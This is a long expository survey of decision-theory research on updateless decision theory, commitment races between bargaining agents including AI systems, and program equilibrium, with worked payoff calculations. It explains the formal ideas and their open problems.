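Here p is the agent's prior, meaning its probabilities before it learns anything, and u is its utility. The agent picks the policy with the highest expected utility under p. In counterfactual mugging, paying when asked has an expected value of $4,950 and refusing has an expected value of $0, so the agent pays. It knows that the coin landed heads, but it still evaluates its policies with the probabilities it had before the toss.

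An updateless agent can still use information. "Press the red button if the light is red and the blue one if it is blue" is a policy, and it may well be the best one. The agent responds to each observation in the way that looked best before it observed anything.

Wei Dai's first version of UDT chose one action at a time. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) gives an example of how this can fail. An agent presses a red or a green button, forgets which one it pressed, and then has to press again, knowing that this is the second time. It gets $10 for pressing green twice, $5 for pressing red twice, and nothing otherwise. Suppose it thinks there is a chance q that it pressed green the first time, whatever it does now. Then green is worth 10q and red is worth 5(1 − q), so it presses red if q is below 1/3. Choosing the whole policy at once avoids this, because always pressing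 green earns more than always pressing red.

### Why an agent would want to be updateless

If a CDT agent hears about Omega's game before the toss, it will want to bind itself to pay. Nesov suggests a contract under which the agent loses $1,000 to a third party if it refuses Omega. After heads, refusing then costs $1,000 and paying costs $100, so the agent pays. But one contract covers only one game, so an agent that expects many such cases, including some it can't list in advance, does better to change itself to always follow the policy that looked best beforehand.

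Omega is far-fetched, but some realistic cases have the same structure. Retaliating after a nuclear attack leaves a country worse off and undoes none of the damage, yet others are less likely to attack a country that they expect to retaliate. The country benefits from a policy of retaliation when the policy deters an attack and it never has to retaliate.

Philosophers call an agent sophisticated if it foresees what it will later choose and plans around that. A sophisticated agent expects to refuse Omega and does refuse, so its actions always match its plans. But if it could rewrite itself before the toss, it would still turn itself into an agent that pays, as Wei Dai points out in the discussion of Soto's *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024). Demski and colleagues prove that an agent already following the UDT formula would not want to rewrite itself in situations where payoffs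 depend only on how the agent behaves.

None of this shows that you should pay if you never bound yourself to do so. A defender of CDT can accept everything above and still say that paying after heads is a mistake, just as she says one-boxing is.

UDT can serve as a standard for judging decisions or as a procedure for making them. The standard defines a good decision as one that belongs to the policy that was best under the prior. An agent might adopt the procedure for any reason. The defender of CDT could adopt it because doing so has good effects, while rejecting the standard. Someone else might accept the standard but use a procedure that needs less computation, because nobody can search through every policy. *Open-minded updatelessness* (Macé, Clifton and Kollin, 2023) also treats updatelessness as a way of planning, which an agent could combine with either EDT or FDT.

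### Which prior?

The examples so far specified the prior, but a real agent has to supply its own. In *Coherent Care*, Abram Demski counts this requirement as a disadvantage of UDT, since EDT needs only the agent's beliefs at the moment of choice, and CDT needs only those beliefs and some causal information.

Whether paying is the better policy can depend on the prior. Another reader of Nesov's post imagined a second being, No-mega, that gives $10,000 to people who would have refused Omega. Let p be the chance of meeting No-mega rather than Omega. In advance, paying Omega is worth $4,950 × (1 − p) and refusing is worth $10,000 × p, so paying is better only if p is below about 0.33. An updateless agent uses the p from its prior even after it has met Omega and knows it won't meet No-mega.

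Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024) turns this into a general problem about learning. Suppose an agent's prior gives a 50% chance of living in Lizard World, where lizards reward anyone whose policy is to update on everything. If the reward is large enough, the agent will refuse Omega on Earth, however much evidence it gets that it lives on Earth. An agent that has to learn about an unfamiliar world needs a prior that gives some weight to many strange possibilities, and some of those are likely to work like Lizard World.

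In another of Demski's examples, Omega returns every week and asks for another $100 because of the same coin toss. Under UDT you pay every time, since your prior still gives each side of the coin one half. By the hundredth week, you may feel foolish for giving up so much to benefit a world that never existed.

Demski considers a rule called Eventual Learning, under which the agent acts on a prior that it updates after a delay. The agent would pay Omega for a while, then stop once it had updated its prior on the result of the toss. But before the toss, it would have preferred never to stop paying, so it has a reason to get rid of the rule. Demski uses the rule to show how UDT can fail to learn, but does not insist that rational agents must follow it.

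UDT does follow the evidence when the agent's response to it affects nothing in possible worlds where the evidence is different. Demski and colleagues show this with a coin for which every degree of bias is equally likely, and Omega lets you watch some practice tosses first. If what Omega does after tails depends only on how you would have responded to those same practice tosses, the best policy with the stakes above is to pay unless the tosses suggest that the chance of heads is above 100/101. If your chance of getting the $10,000 instead depends on how often you would have paid across all the practice tosses you might have seen, the best policy is to ignore the tosses and always pay.

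### When the coin is a fact of arithmetic

Omega could use a digit of pi instead of a coin. It asks you for $100 if the trillionth digit is even, and gives you $10,000 if the digit is odd and you would have paid had it been even. Before you do any calculation, each case looks equally likely, so a policy of paying again has an expected value of $4,950. But if you calculate the digit and find that it is even, it could never have been odd, and you would be paying to do well in a world that could not have existed. Logical updatelessness means following the policy that looked best before you worked out such facts.

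It isn't clear which facts the agent should treat this way. Paying seems reasonable for the trillionth digit of pi, and silly for the first, which everyone knows is 3. The formula doesn't settle this, because it takes the prior as given. Demski writes in *Coherent Care* that one of the main philosophical questions for supporters of UDT is which mathematical truths the prior should already contain.

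The game also depends on a logical counterfactual. If the digit is odd, Omega must work out what you would have done if it had been even, although no correct calculation would have shown it to be even. The previous section found no accepted account of such counterfactuals.

A third difficulty is that the agent's prior may be poor. Before an ordinary coin toss, the agent can think as long as it likes, so its prior can be sensible. But thinking about arithmetic is a way of learning about it, so the prior has to come from before the agent has thought much. Demski and colleagues call such an agent's prior "terrible". Under logical induction, a market-based method for assigning probabilities to mathematical claims, the early probabilities can be almost anything.

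Even writing down the policies is hard, because an agent that learns by thinking has no clear list of possible observations. Demski and colleagues suggest using the agent's entire belief state in place of an observation. But a sentence describing that state is far longer than any sentence to which the agent has yet assigned a probability. They sketch a possible fix and leave several other problems open.

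An agent could compromise by being updateless about observations but updating on calculations. One participant in the discussion of Soto's essay defends this because the agent would still pay Omega in a game decided by an ordinary coin and would never have a reason to avoid thinking. The agent would lose money if Omega used digits of pi instead, but such games may be rare. Soto doubts that there is a sharp line between observation and calculation, and worries that other agents won't follow the same rule and may exploit those that do.

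### The trade-off between learning and holding to a plan

Soto's essay argues that the problem with priors is more than a technical gap. An agent whose actions depend on what it learns can respond well to its situation, but other agents can exploit that dependence. In Chicken, a driver who looks first and swerves whenever the other drives on will never crash, but anyone who knows this about her will drive on. A driver who goes straight whatever she sees may make others swerve, or may crash.

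The better policy depends on how likely the others are to give way, and an updateless agent estimates this from its prior. If the prior is badly wrong, the agent can see the other car coming straight at it and still not swerve, because going straight looked best in advance. Agents with different priors may also choose policies that clash, even if each reasons perfectly from its own prior.

If an agent learns everything and then decides which information to use, that decision will depend on everything it has learned, so others could take advantage of the agent just as before. If the agent instead makes the decision without relying on what it has learned, it is back to acting on its prior.

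Eliezer Yudkowsky, who developed FDT with Soares, disagrees. He replies to Soto that an updateless agent never needs to stay ignorant, because learning just means responding to new information as its past self would have wanted. The only exception is when another agent would punish it for knowing something, and Yudkowsky expects that agent to lose by punishing it. Another participant adds that an updateless agent can adopt a policy of updating whenever that looks best, so it should do at least as well as an agent that always updates.

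Soto accepts that updateless agents needn't avoid information. They still have to decide in advance which information their actions will depend on, and no rule for deciding this works for every prior. The policy they choose is at least as good as always updating when judged by the prior, but the prior may be wrong.

This reflects a broader disagreement about whether very capable agents will find a way around such problems. It is usually sensible to expect them to solve what we can't. Soto replies that this works for tasks of fixed difficulty, such as beating a human at Go, but not for beating a copy of yourself, which doesn't get easier as you improve. Bargaining may be more like the second task, because smarter agents get better at both cooperating and taking a larger share. I see no reason in this exchange to think that either effect must outweigh the other.

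It is also unclear which kind of agent would last longer. An agent that stakes everything on its prior may win a great deal or lose it all, like a gambler who always bets her whole fortune at good odds. An agent that always adapts avoids the worst losses but may gradually give up its resources to others that exploit it.

### Keeping the plan open to revision

Macé and colleagues look for a middle way by asking what an updateless agent should do when it thinks of a possibility it had never considered. In their version of Chicken, Alice faces a driver who predicts her perfectly and moves first. She gets 0 if he swerves and she drives on, −1 if she swerves after he drives on, and −10 if they crash. Alice plans to drive on no matter what he does, expecting him to foresee this and swerve.

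He drives on anyway. It now occurs to Alice that some drivers are crazy and drive on whatever they predict. If she is closed-minded, she ignores the new idea and crashes. If she is open-minded, she works out what probability c she should have given to crazy drivers before she saw this one drive on. Under that revised prior, her original plan is worth −10c and a plan to swerve when he drives on is worth −1, so she swerves if c is above 1/10. With ordinary updating, she would swerve whatever c was, because he has already driven on.

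Open-mindedness can be exploited. A driver who isn't crazy can drive on just to make Alice consider that he might be, and she then gets −1 instead of the 0 her original plan would have got her. Macé and colleagues show that an agent can't always follow the best policy under its revised prior and also be safe from this trick. They would accept the risk, because the alternative is to follow a policy that Alice herself now thinks was a mistake from the start.

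An agent may have reason to revise its prior when it discovers new possibilities. Someone who helped write the original proposal, commenting on *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, adds that the agent may also find better principles for setting priors. This is harder to plan for. Suppose an AI commits to do whatever a wiser version of itself would have wanted at the start, where "wiser" means having all the hypotheses and principles for setting priors that it later discovers. Years later, it concludes that good reasoning doesn't use priors at all. Its commitment still requires it to choose one, so it is stuck with an outdated idea of its wiser self. A looser definition of "wiser" would avoid this, but the looser the definition, the less the commitment rules out.

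Demski's *Geometric UDT* (2025) makes a more specific proposal, for an AI that has to learn what people value. In its example, people are equally likely to value puppies or rainbows, and the AI will soon find out which. Filling the world with puppies is worth 90 if people value puppies, and filling it with rainbows is worth 100 if they value rainbows. Waiting to learn which they value and making that has an expected value of ½ × 90 + ½ × 100 = 95, while always making rainbows has an expected value of 50, so a UDT agent acts on what it learns.

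Now suppose that people who value puppies care just as much about puppies in the world where people value rainbows, and that people who value rainbows care just as much about rainbows in the world where people value puppies. Always making rainbows is then worth ½ × 200 = 100, and acting on the evidence is still worth 95. So the UDT agent makes rainbows even after it learns that people value puppies.

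Demski's remedy is to choose a policy as if the two hypotheses were bargaining with each other. If they fail to agree, the AI does what an updating agent would do. Otherwise it picks the policy that maximizes the product of their gains over that fallback. In this example no policy improves on the fallback for both hypotheses, so the AI acts on what it learns. The method fails if two hypotheses are exact opposites, because any gain for one is a loss for the other and the best available product is always zero.

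One reader objected that if people really care about both worlds equally, the AI should make rainbows, since they take fewer resources to make. Demski agrees, provided the equal split describes what people want. But if people have one true set of values and the split only reflects ignorance of it, always making rainbows risks a disaster that the AI could have avoided. So the disagreement is partly about what a prior represents.

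### The priors that real agents start from

How much trouble an updateless agent gets into depends on its prior. The prior may give so little weight to anything like Lizard World that the agent does well by following ordinary evidence. Soto thinks almost all deliberation is probably mostly safe, because of agents' heuristics and values. The greater danger is an agent that fixes its policy early, while its probabilities are still arbitrary, especially if it expects others to back down. If its rivals also expect it to back down, they may all rush to commit before any of them has learned enough to choose well.

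Two agents that both follow UDT perfectly could cooperate or crash, depending on what each believed about the other before they met. For artificial agents, those beliefs would come from how people built and trained them, and from how much the agents had thought before they stopped revising their plans.

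## Races to commit first

Agents can end up in such a rush without being updateless. Daniel Kokotajlo set out the general argument in *The Commitment Races problem* (2019), which concerns agents that choose purely by expected consequences and don't care how their options came about. If someone has already locked in a threat against such an agent, the agent treats the threat as part of the situation and does whatever now has the best results.

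1. Such an agent gives in to a credible demand whenever giving in costs it less than resisting.
2. It also makes demands whenever it expects the other side to give in.
3. When two of these agents meet, one may already have committed by the time the other learns of it. That agent gets most of what it wants.
4. Each therefore gains by committing before it learns what the other has committed to.
5. Learning and thinking take time, so each has a reason to commit sooner, and in greater ignorance, than would be best for the two of them together.
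6. If both commit before either learns of the other's commitment, they may be stuck with demands that can't both be met.

Kokotajlo calls these agents cowards because of step 1 and bullies because of step 2. Concern for reputation usually restrains them. Even a purely calculating child won't hand over her lunch money if she expects that giving in will bring more bullying tomorrow. The argument matters where the stakes are too high, or reputation too weak, for this restraint to work.

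An agent commits first when the other agent's decision depends on its own, regardless of the order on a clock. Suppose one agent fixed its demand this morning after a second's thought, while another, a century old, has only now begun to consider what agents like the first would demand. When the older agent works out the answer, it finds a commitment already in place, so it is second. An agent can put itself second just by thinking carefully about the other.

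The commitments don't have to be aggressive. In Kokotajlo's main example, two AI systems think about game theory for a while and then modify themselves to punish anyone who bullies them. They have slightly different standards for what counts as bullying. Years later they meet, each sees the other's reasonable request as an attack, and neither can back down.

The philosopher Derek Parfit described a smaller disaster of this kind in 1984. Two people who can't deceive each other share an island. One has a bomb and has made himself someone who always carries out his threats, which lets him force the other to work for him. She escapes by making herself someone who always ignores threats. Then he forgets that she has changed and threatens to blow up the island unless she gives him a coconut. She ignores the threat, he carries it out, and they both die.

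An agent can't become the first to commit just by reasoning as though it were. In *Weakly Self-Ratifying Strategies*, Gibbard (1992) considers two drivers in Chicken who choose at the same moment. Each assumes that the other would foresee any choice she made and respond to it. Driving on then looks best to both, so they crash. Gibbard compares this to a test on which you win prizes of $58 and $67 if you tick the correct total. You are good at arithmetic, so you can be confident that whatever total you tick will be right. It would still be silly to tick $130 instead of the correct $125 because you would prefer the larger sum. In the same way, a driver can be confident that the other will foresee her actual choice, even though the other would not have foreseen a different one.

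So the race needs a real connection between one agent's commitment and the other's decision, such as a visible act or a prediction based on the agent's code. Even between agents that can read each other's code, prediction has limits. Gibbard imagines two robots playing a jumping game in which one tries to land on the same foot as the other, and the other tries to avoid this. They can't both predict each other in time, because then one would always match and the other would always avoid a match. In Chicken, an agent that fails to predict the other might do better, because one that correctly predicts that the other will drive on has to swerve.

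### What a race can cost

The 100-unit demand game shows how much agents can lose in a race. In the following illustrative model, two AI systems can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a disputed resource, and each needs some time to verify what the other has done. The setup resembles one in Anthony DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026), written for the Center on Long-Term Risk.

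Suppose each agent either locks in a demand d above 50 or waits, and can't see the other's move in time to respond. If both wait, they split the units evenly. If only one locks in d, the other takes what is left.

| | Other waits | Other locks in d |
|---|---|---|
| **Wait** | 50, 50 | 100 − d, d |
| **Lock in d** | d, 100 − d | 0, 0 |

Let p be the chance that the other agent locks in its demand. The two options are then worth

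- locking in: (1 − p) × d
- waiting: (1 − p) × 50 + p × (100 − d).

These are equal when

p = (d − 50)/50.

In the symmetric equilibrium, each agent locks in its demand with this probability. (There are also two equilibria in which one agent locks in and the other waits. They waste nothing, but the agents have no way to settle who does which.)

| Demand d | Chance that each locks in | Chance of conflict | Each expects |
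|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 20% | 4% | 48 |
| 75 | 50% | 25% | 37.5 |
| 90 | 80% | 64% | 18 |

If neither could commit, each would get 50. Larger demands cause more conflict because they make waiting less attractive. An agent that waits and then faces a demand for 90 gets only 10, so it loses little by risking a conflict instead.

A more destructive conflict can leave the agents better off on average, because fewer of them risk it. If conflict also destroyed 50 units that each agent already had, the chance of locking in would fall to (d − 50)/100. At d = 60, the agents would fight 1% of the time and each would expect 49 units. At d = 90, they would fight 16% of the time and each would expect 34.

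All these figures assume that each agent correctly judges how likely the other is to commit. If both think the chance is lower than (d − 50)/50, both lock in and conflict is certain. At d = 60, this happens if each thinks the other is 15% likely to commit. At d = 90, an agent locks in unless it thinks the other is at least 80% likely to commit.

Agents provably have an incentive to commit to a demand if the commitment is binding, an agent that waited will believe it and give in, and neither agent sees the other's move in time to respond. Most proposed ways to avoid the race try to remove one of these assumptions.

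### Promises with exceptions

An agent could lock in a demand for 60 "unless the other side has locked in an incompatible demand". DiGiovanni finds that this exception invites exploitation. If others expect the agent to back down when demands clash, they can gain by making high demands. Each agent therefore has a reason to leave the exception out.

The model gives the same result if two promises with this exception cancel out and lead to an even split. An agent that makes the promise then earns 50 against another that does the same and 40 against an unconditional demand for 60, just as it did by waiting. Each agent therefore drops the exception 20% of the time, and they fight 4% of the time.

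Longer lists of exceptions have a similar weakness. Thinking of good exceptions takes time, and in that time an agent may also realize that certain opponents will threaten it whatever it does. If it writes an exception for them, it has given in to their threats before meeting them.

Conditional promises work in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where "I will cooperate if you do" gets both players something they prefer to mutual defection. DiGiovanni's *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023) warns against generalizing from this. Agents in problems like the Prisoner's Dilemma agree on which outcome to aim for and only need a way to reach it, but in bargaining they want different outcomes, and a conditional promise doesn't determine which one they get.

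### Updatelessness

An updateless agent seems to have no need to race, because it can wait until it faces a demand and then do whatever it would have wanted to commit to beforehand. DiGiovanni accepts that this could prevent some careless commitments. For example, an agent might have committed to one standard of fairness only because it had never thought of another. If it revises its prior when it discovers overlooked possibilities, as Macé and colleagues propose, it can drop the commitment.

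But two updateless agents with different priors can still choose plans that clash, and faster verification wouldn't help them. As DiGiovanni observes, neither lets its demand depend on the other's, so they are again playing a game of Chicken where both move at once.

DiGiovanni also questions whether other agents would believe that an agent is updateless. Acting on everything you know works well in nearly all decisions, so an updateless agent has to overcome a strong tendency to use all its knowledge, and convince others that it will ignore some of it at the critical moment. Becoming updateless is itself a very broad commitment. Macé and colleagues worry that a race could push early AI systems to make this commitment before they are aware of possibilities that would have changed their minds.

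### A compulsory delay

Under the boomerang protocol, agents publish their commitments on a shared system, such as a blockchain or an international body. Each commitment stays tentative for a fixed period. Before the period ends, the agent submits a sealed decision to keep or withdraw the commitment, and reveals it once the period is over. The second agent to publish can make its decision depend on the first agent's decision, but the first normally can't do the reverse.

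Suppose Alice publishes a commitment to drive on, and Bob publishes the same commitment a second later, before he has seen hers. In ordinary Chicken they would be certain to crash, but here they have a minute to notice the clash. Bob submits "withdraw if Alice keeps hers", Alice submits "keep", and Bob swerves.

They can also use the delay to find an outcome that is better for both. In the protocol's example, Alice gets 10 if she drives on and Bob swerves, while Bob gets −20 because swerving damages his car. Bob could instead suggest that they both stop, and offer to admit publicly that she is braver and pay her 1. She would get 11 and he would get −1. An extra rule lets Alice make her withdrawal conditional on Bob's promise to do this, even though his promise becomes binding later than hers.

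If the second agent always withdraws, the protocol removes the waste in the demand game. If both agents rush to lock in d and each is equally likely to be first, each expects 50, whatever d is. The agents still race to be first, but losing the race no longer leads to a conflict.

Bob doesn't have to withdraw his commitment, however. He could keep it in the hope that Alice will be scared into withdrawing hers. Both decisions are sealed, so this is Chicken again, except that both players now know who is expected to give way. The sealing can also fail. The protocol allows anyone who learns a decision early to cancel the commitment, which discourages agents from revealing their decisions. But an agent might pay a trusted third party to submit its decision, and then announce the decision.

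The largest difficulty is getting every agent to use the system. An agent that can bind itself elsewhere avoids the delay. Agents that only predict each other, and never communicate, have no shared system to publish on.

### Making commitment unprofitable

Another approach is to give in only some of the time. Mikhail Samin's *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them* works through a version of Chicken in which each driver gets −100 if they crash and 0 if both swerve. If only one swerves, that driver gets −1 and the other gets 5. If they toss a coin to decide who swerves, each expects 2, and Samin treats this as the fair result.

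Against a driver who has committed to going straight, Samin recommends swerving with a probability of 97%. The committed driver then expects

0.97 × 5 − 0.03 × 100 = 1.85,

which is less than the 2 she could have had by agreeing to the coin toss. The driver who follows this rule pays for the deterrent. He expects −3.97 in such a meeting, compared with −1 if he always swerved.

A more general version treats the choice of a decision procedure as a move in the game. The procedure first looks for a plan that both agents consider fair. If it finds none, it does the best it can for its owner while ensuring that the other agent gets slightly less than it would have under the plan the owner considers fair. The other agent then does best by going along with the owner's fair plan, and it benefits from studying the procedure before deciding. Neither agent would need to fear learning about the other.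 Both would still lose something if their ideas of fairness differed, since each would penalize the other.

Samin expects capable agents to solve the problem this way. In the discussion of *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, DiGiovanni replies that the rule deters only agents that know about it. Another agent may have committed earlier, when it expected you to follow a different policy. Its commitment then turns out badly for both of you, even though it was a sensible bet given what the agent believed then.

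The rule also has a problem with opponents that don't respond to incentives. Samin would apply it even to a stone with "Threat" written on it. But a commenter under the post acknowledges that agents following UDT or FDT would by default swerve for a boulder if swerving has no effect on how many boulders they encounter. An agent that made itself enough like a boulder, for reasons unrelated to how others respond, could therefore still make them swerve.

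### Committing without looking

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (April 2025; ASI is artificial superintelligence) argues that an agent in a race can think for as long as it likes about what to demand, provided it doesn't simulate the other agent and read its commitment. On this view, every capable agent knows this and so will commit before looking. No agent can then gain by committing to an extreme demand, because the others won't have seen it in time to give in. They will therefore choose moderate demands that are roughly compatible.

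The essay adds a penalty to stop small misjudgments from turning into disasters. Suppose each agent has committed to taking 51 units of the 100. It lets the other keep 49, and it destroys another half unit of the other's share for every unit by which its own share falls short of 51. Each agent's final share x must satisfy

x = 49 − ½ × (51 − x),

so each ends up with 47. An overlap of 2 units costs them 6 in total. The extra punishment is there to deter large demands. Without it, an agent could demand 70 in case the other had asked for only 30, and be no worse off if the guess was wrong.

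By the same rule, two agents that both demanded 60 would keep 20 each instead of getting nothing. This makes a clash less harmful, but it also makes agents more willing to risk one. In the demand game, this change raises the chance that each agent locks in a demand for 60 from 20% to 33%. They clash 11% of the time, and each expects about 46.7 rather than 48. The essay's argument therefore depends on agents choosing moderate demands to begin with.

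Its author soon found two problems. First, thinking carefully about what to demand may involve imagining the other agent, perhaps accurately enough to be influenced by it. This lowered the author's confidence in the solution to 75%.

The second came a few days later, and the author called it "potentially fatal". Suppose you commit to a fair demand, except that you will give in to any agent that committed irrevocably before it could have known about this exception. You do better against such agents than you would without the exception, and you don't encourage more of them, because none of them committed in response to it. But if enough agents add this exception, an agent that commits blindly to a large demand wins after all, as long as it doesn't know that it will.

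The author still thought the penalty might stop a small overlap from becoming a disaster. A commenter offered another defence, which is that refusing a rock's demand punishes whoever decided to become a rock. If most rocks were once agents trying to hide an unfair decision, others will learn to suspect all rocks and refuse them. The author thought this might better explain why races would end fairly, but had become less certain that they would. The defence works only if an agent deciding whether to become a rock can at least roughly predict how others will treat rocks.

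### Would capable agents avoid the race?

The best reason to expect capable agents to avoid these races is that large demands are worth making only if enough other agents give in. Suppose a share r of the agents that wait would refuse any demand above 50, even if they got nothing as a result. Locking in a demand for 60 is then worth at most 60 × (1 − r), which is less than 50 once r exceeds 1/6. For a demand of 90, the threshold is 4/9. A minority of such agents can therefore ensure that no one gains by committing to a large demand.

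Agents that resist unfair treatment even when doing so harms them may be common. People resent such treatment and often resist it in this way, and AI systems might learn similar habits from them. Few agents are likely to start out as purely calculating as those in Kokotajlo's argument. An agent can also study bargaining in general before it thinks about any particular opponent, which reduces the pressure to commit in ignorance. An agent that can bind itself has more reason to be careful, since it won't be able to change its mind.

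Like the optimists, DiGiovanni expects smart agents to avoid catastrophic conflict on the whole, and fair demands to be more common than aggressive ones because more kinds of agents accept them. But DiGiovanni disagrees with them about whether an agent can solve the problem by committing to a fair demand and penalizing unfair ones.

This works if nearly every agent does the same, but DiGiovanni sees little reason to expect that. Two agents with the same decision theory can still model a situation differently or notice different evidence about others. They may also learn different ways of bargaining from experience, because the best way depends on whom an agent has met.

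Commitment also works if the other agent looks at your policy and picks the best response to it. But the other agent may refuse to do that for the same reason you did, to avoid being exploited. One reader suggested that an agent could read its counterpart's code and see that the counterpart will reject a large demand. DiGiovanni answers that an agent that commits to a large demand can equally hope that others will read its code and lower theirs.

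Agents therefore still have an incentive to limit how much their decisions depend on each other's, however intelligent they are. They may not often act on it, since an agent that believes many others are stubborn will make a modest demand. But the incentive means that intelligence alone doesn't guarantee a peaceful outcome, because two intelligent agents can disagree about how stubborn the other is likely to be.

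### How early, how believably and after how much thought

How often races happen, and how badly they end, depends on facts about the agents that we can't learn from a proof. One is how believably they can commit. People are bad at this. As a toddler, a friend of Kokotajlo's used to tell her parents that she would hold her breath until they gave her candy, but fortunately she couldn't bind herself to do it. An AI system might be able to alter its own code or, as DiGiovanni suggests, deploy another system bound to instructions that others can audit. Kokotajlo adds that some AI systems may be harder to retaliate against than people are. But even readable code may not show whether an agent is really committed, because someone else may be ready to undo the commitment, like a friend waiting to hand a new steering wheel to a driver who has thrown hers out.

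An ordinary agent that is slower to commit will give in to the other side's demand if it can verify the commitment almost as soon as it is made. The outcome may be unfair, but nobody fights. Fighting becomes a danger when there is a long gap between one side committing and the other finding out, and that gap could be very long for agents that bind themselves years before they meet.

The remaining question is how much agents think before they commit. DiGiovanni points out that a system could become powerful enough to enter high-stakes bargaining while still reasoning poorly about it. Its developers could also make a bad commitment on its behalf. Early commitments can look attractive. When Kokotajlo first learned about updatelessness, he resolved to be updateless from then on, and he was later glad that he could not make the resolution binding.

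## Agents that can read one another's decision procedures

Commitment races go badly because each side binds itself before it can respond to what the other has done. Programs that read each other's code can avoid this. A program can specify a response to every program it might meet, so two players can commit at the same time and still make each commitment depend on the other.

In a program game, each player submits a computer program to play an ordinary game, such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, on their behalf. Each program receives the other's source code and outputs an action, and the players get the payoffs for those actions. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of the program game, meaning a set of programs from which no player gains by switching to another program.

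### Copies and near-copies

The oldest program in this literature cooperates only with an exact copy of itself. If both players use it, mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma is an equilibrium, because a player who switches to any other program gets at most 1 instead of 3.

This equilibrium is fragile. Critch (2016) points out in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* that the two programs will defect if one programmer adds a comment, although comments don't affect what a program does. Translating one program into another language has the same result. In Filan's interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026), Oesterheld gives the example of a player who writes "if the programs differ, defect, and otherwise cooperate". Reordering the same rule in this way is enough to end cooperation. Players can agree on an exact text if they talk beforehand,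 but probably not if they write their programs separately, perhaps years apart.

Analysing another program's code is hard in practice. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) recounts a 2013 tournament in which programs received each other's code. Analysis proved so unreliable that the top finishers ignored their opponents' code. Filan took part in a later tournament with strict limits on program length and running time, and found that crude checks were better than nothing. Many entrants searched the other program for text that would mean "cooperate" if it stood alone. Such checks are easy to fool. Oesterheld recalls an earlier contest in which programs looked for particular words, and the winner contained those words but defected anyway.

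### Cooperating on a proof

A better program would respond to what the other program does, regardless of how that program is written. One candidate searches for a proof that the other program will cooperate with it, then cooperates if it finds one and defects if it doesn't. Some papers call this program FairBot, and others call it DupocBot, for "defect unless proof of cooperation".

It isn't obvious what two DupocBots do when they meet, because each seems to be waiting for a proof about the other. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) report in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* that they asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what would happen. About 95% guessed that the proof searches would fail and both programs would defect.

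The two DupocBots cooperate because of Löb's theorem, which also explains why the five-and-ten agent took the smaller bill. If a formal system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can prove P. Here, P is the sentence "both DupocBots cooperate".

1. Suppose P has a proof.
2. Each program's search then finds a proof that the other cooperates.
3. Each program therefore cooperates, which makes P true.
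4. Steps 1 to 3 use nothing but the source code, so the formal system can go through them too. It proves "if P is provable, then P is true".
5. By Löb's theorem, the system proves P.
6. Each program finds the proof and cooperates.

Submitting DupocBot is also an equilibrium. If the formal system proves only true statements, DupocBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it. A player who faces it can therefore do no better than the 3 from mutual cooperation.

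The same reasoning can lead to defection. CupodBot, the mirror image of DupocBot, cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other program will defect. Two CupodBots defect against each other, even though this rule looks more generous than DupocBot's. The proof is the argument above, with P as the sentence "both CupodBots defect". Critch and colleagues conclude that before human institutions become more transparent, they should adopt a policy of cooperating once they can confirm that the other side will. Two institutions may currently be cooperating only because neither understands the other well enough to predict defection.

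Another program cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation implies the other program's. A similar argument shows that two such programs cooperate with each other and with DupocBot, even though "I will if you will" might seem to leave them stuck. PrudentBot is designed to take advantage of programs that cooperate with everyone. DupocBot cooperates with those programs and gets 3, when it could have defected and got 4. PrudentBot cooperates only if it can also prove that the other program would defect against an unconditional defector.

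### Proofs of limited length

A search through all possible proofs never ends if there is nothing to find, so a real program has to stop at some point. Critch considers a version that searches only proofs of up to k characters. If k is tiny, no useful proof fits, and two copies of the program defect.

To show that they cooperate when k is large, Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. Let p(k) be the statement that two copies with limit k cooperate, and write □ₖ for "has a proof of at most k characters". Because each copy cooperates when it finds such a proof, the formal system can prove

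□ₖ p(k) → p(k), for every k.

Critch's theorem implies that the system can prove p(k) for every k above some threshold. The proof also fits within the limit, because one general argument covers all large values of k, and applying it to a particular k adds little more than the characters needed to write k. A number's length grows much more slowly than the number itself, so the proof always fits once the limit is large enough.

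The theorem also covers programs that aren't copies of each other. Two programs cooperate if each cooperates whenever it finds a proof that the other will, provided each allows longer proofs for opponents with longer code. The two programs can have different authors and be written in different programming languages.

Nobody has worked out how large k must be for a specific formal system. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, lists this as an open problem and suggests starting with two simple programs and tabulating the smallest k at which they cooperate. Search time is another difficulty, because the time needed to try every string in alphabetical order grows exponentially with the length of the proof. Critch and colleagues answer that the theorem holds whatever the search order. If both programs try the known proof first, they finish in a fraction of a second. But the right proof to try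 first depends on how the other program works, so the search may still be slow against an unfamiliar opponent.

### Cooperating on a simulation

A program could also run the other program to see what it does. But the simulated program may start a simulation of its own, and so on without end. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) avoids this with a program that cooperates with a small probability ε. Otherwise, it simulates how the other program would play against it and copies that move.

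When two such programs meet, each program in the chain of simulations has a chance ε of ending it. The chance that the chain reaches n simulations is (1 − ε)ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the programs halt with probability 1. The average number of simulations is (1 − ε)/ε, or 9 if ε is 0.1. The last program in the chain cooperates outright and each program before it copies that choice, so both players always cooperate. Oesterheld compares this to tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's previous move.

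To see whether a player could gain by submitting something else, let y be the probability that the new program cooperates with the simulating program. The simulating program then cooperates with probability

x = ε + (1 − ε) × y.

With the payoffs used here, a player loses 1 by cooperating and gains 3 if the other cooperates. The player who switched therefore expects

1 + 3x − y = 1 + 3ε + (2 − 3ε) × y.

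If ε is less than 2/3, this rises with y, so the player does best by always cooperating and gets 3. If ε is exactly 2/3, every choice gives 3. If ε is greater than 2/3, unconditional cooperation is so frequent that the player does better by defecting. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) gives the same bound.

In practice, a much smaller ε is better. Against an unconditional defector, the program's expected payoff is 1 − ε and the defector's is 1 + 3ε, or 0.9 and 1.3 when ε is 0.1. Lowering ε to 0.01 would bring both payoffs closer to 1, but it would raise the average number of simulations from 9 to 99.

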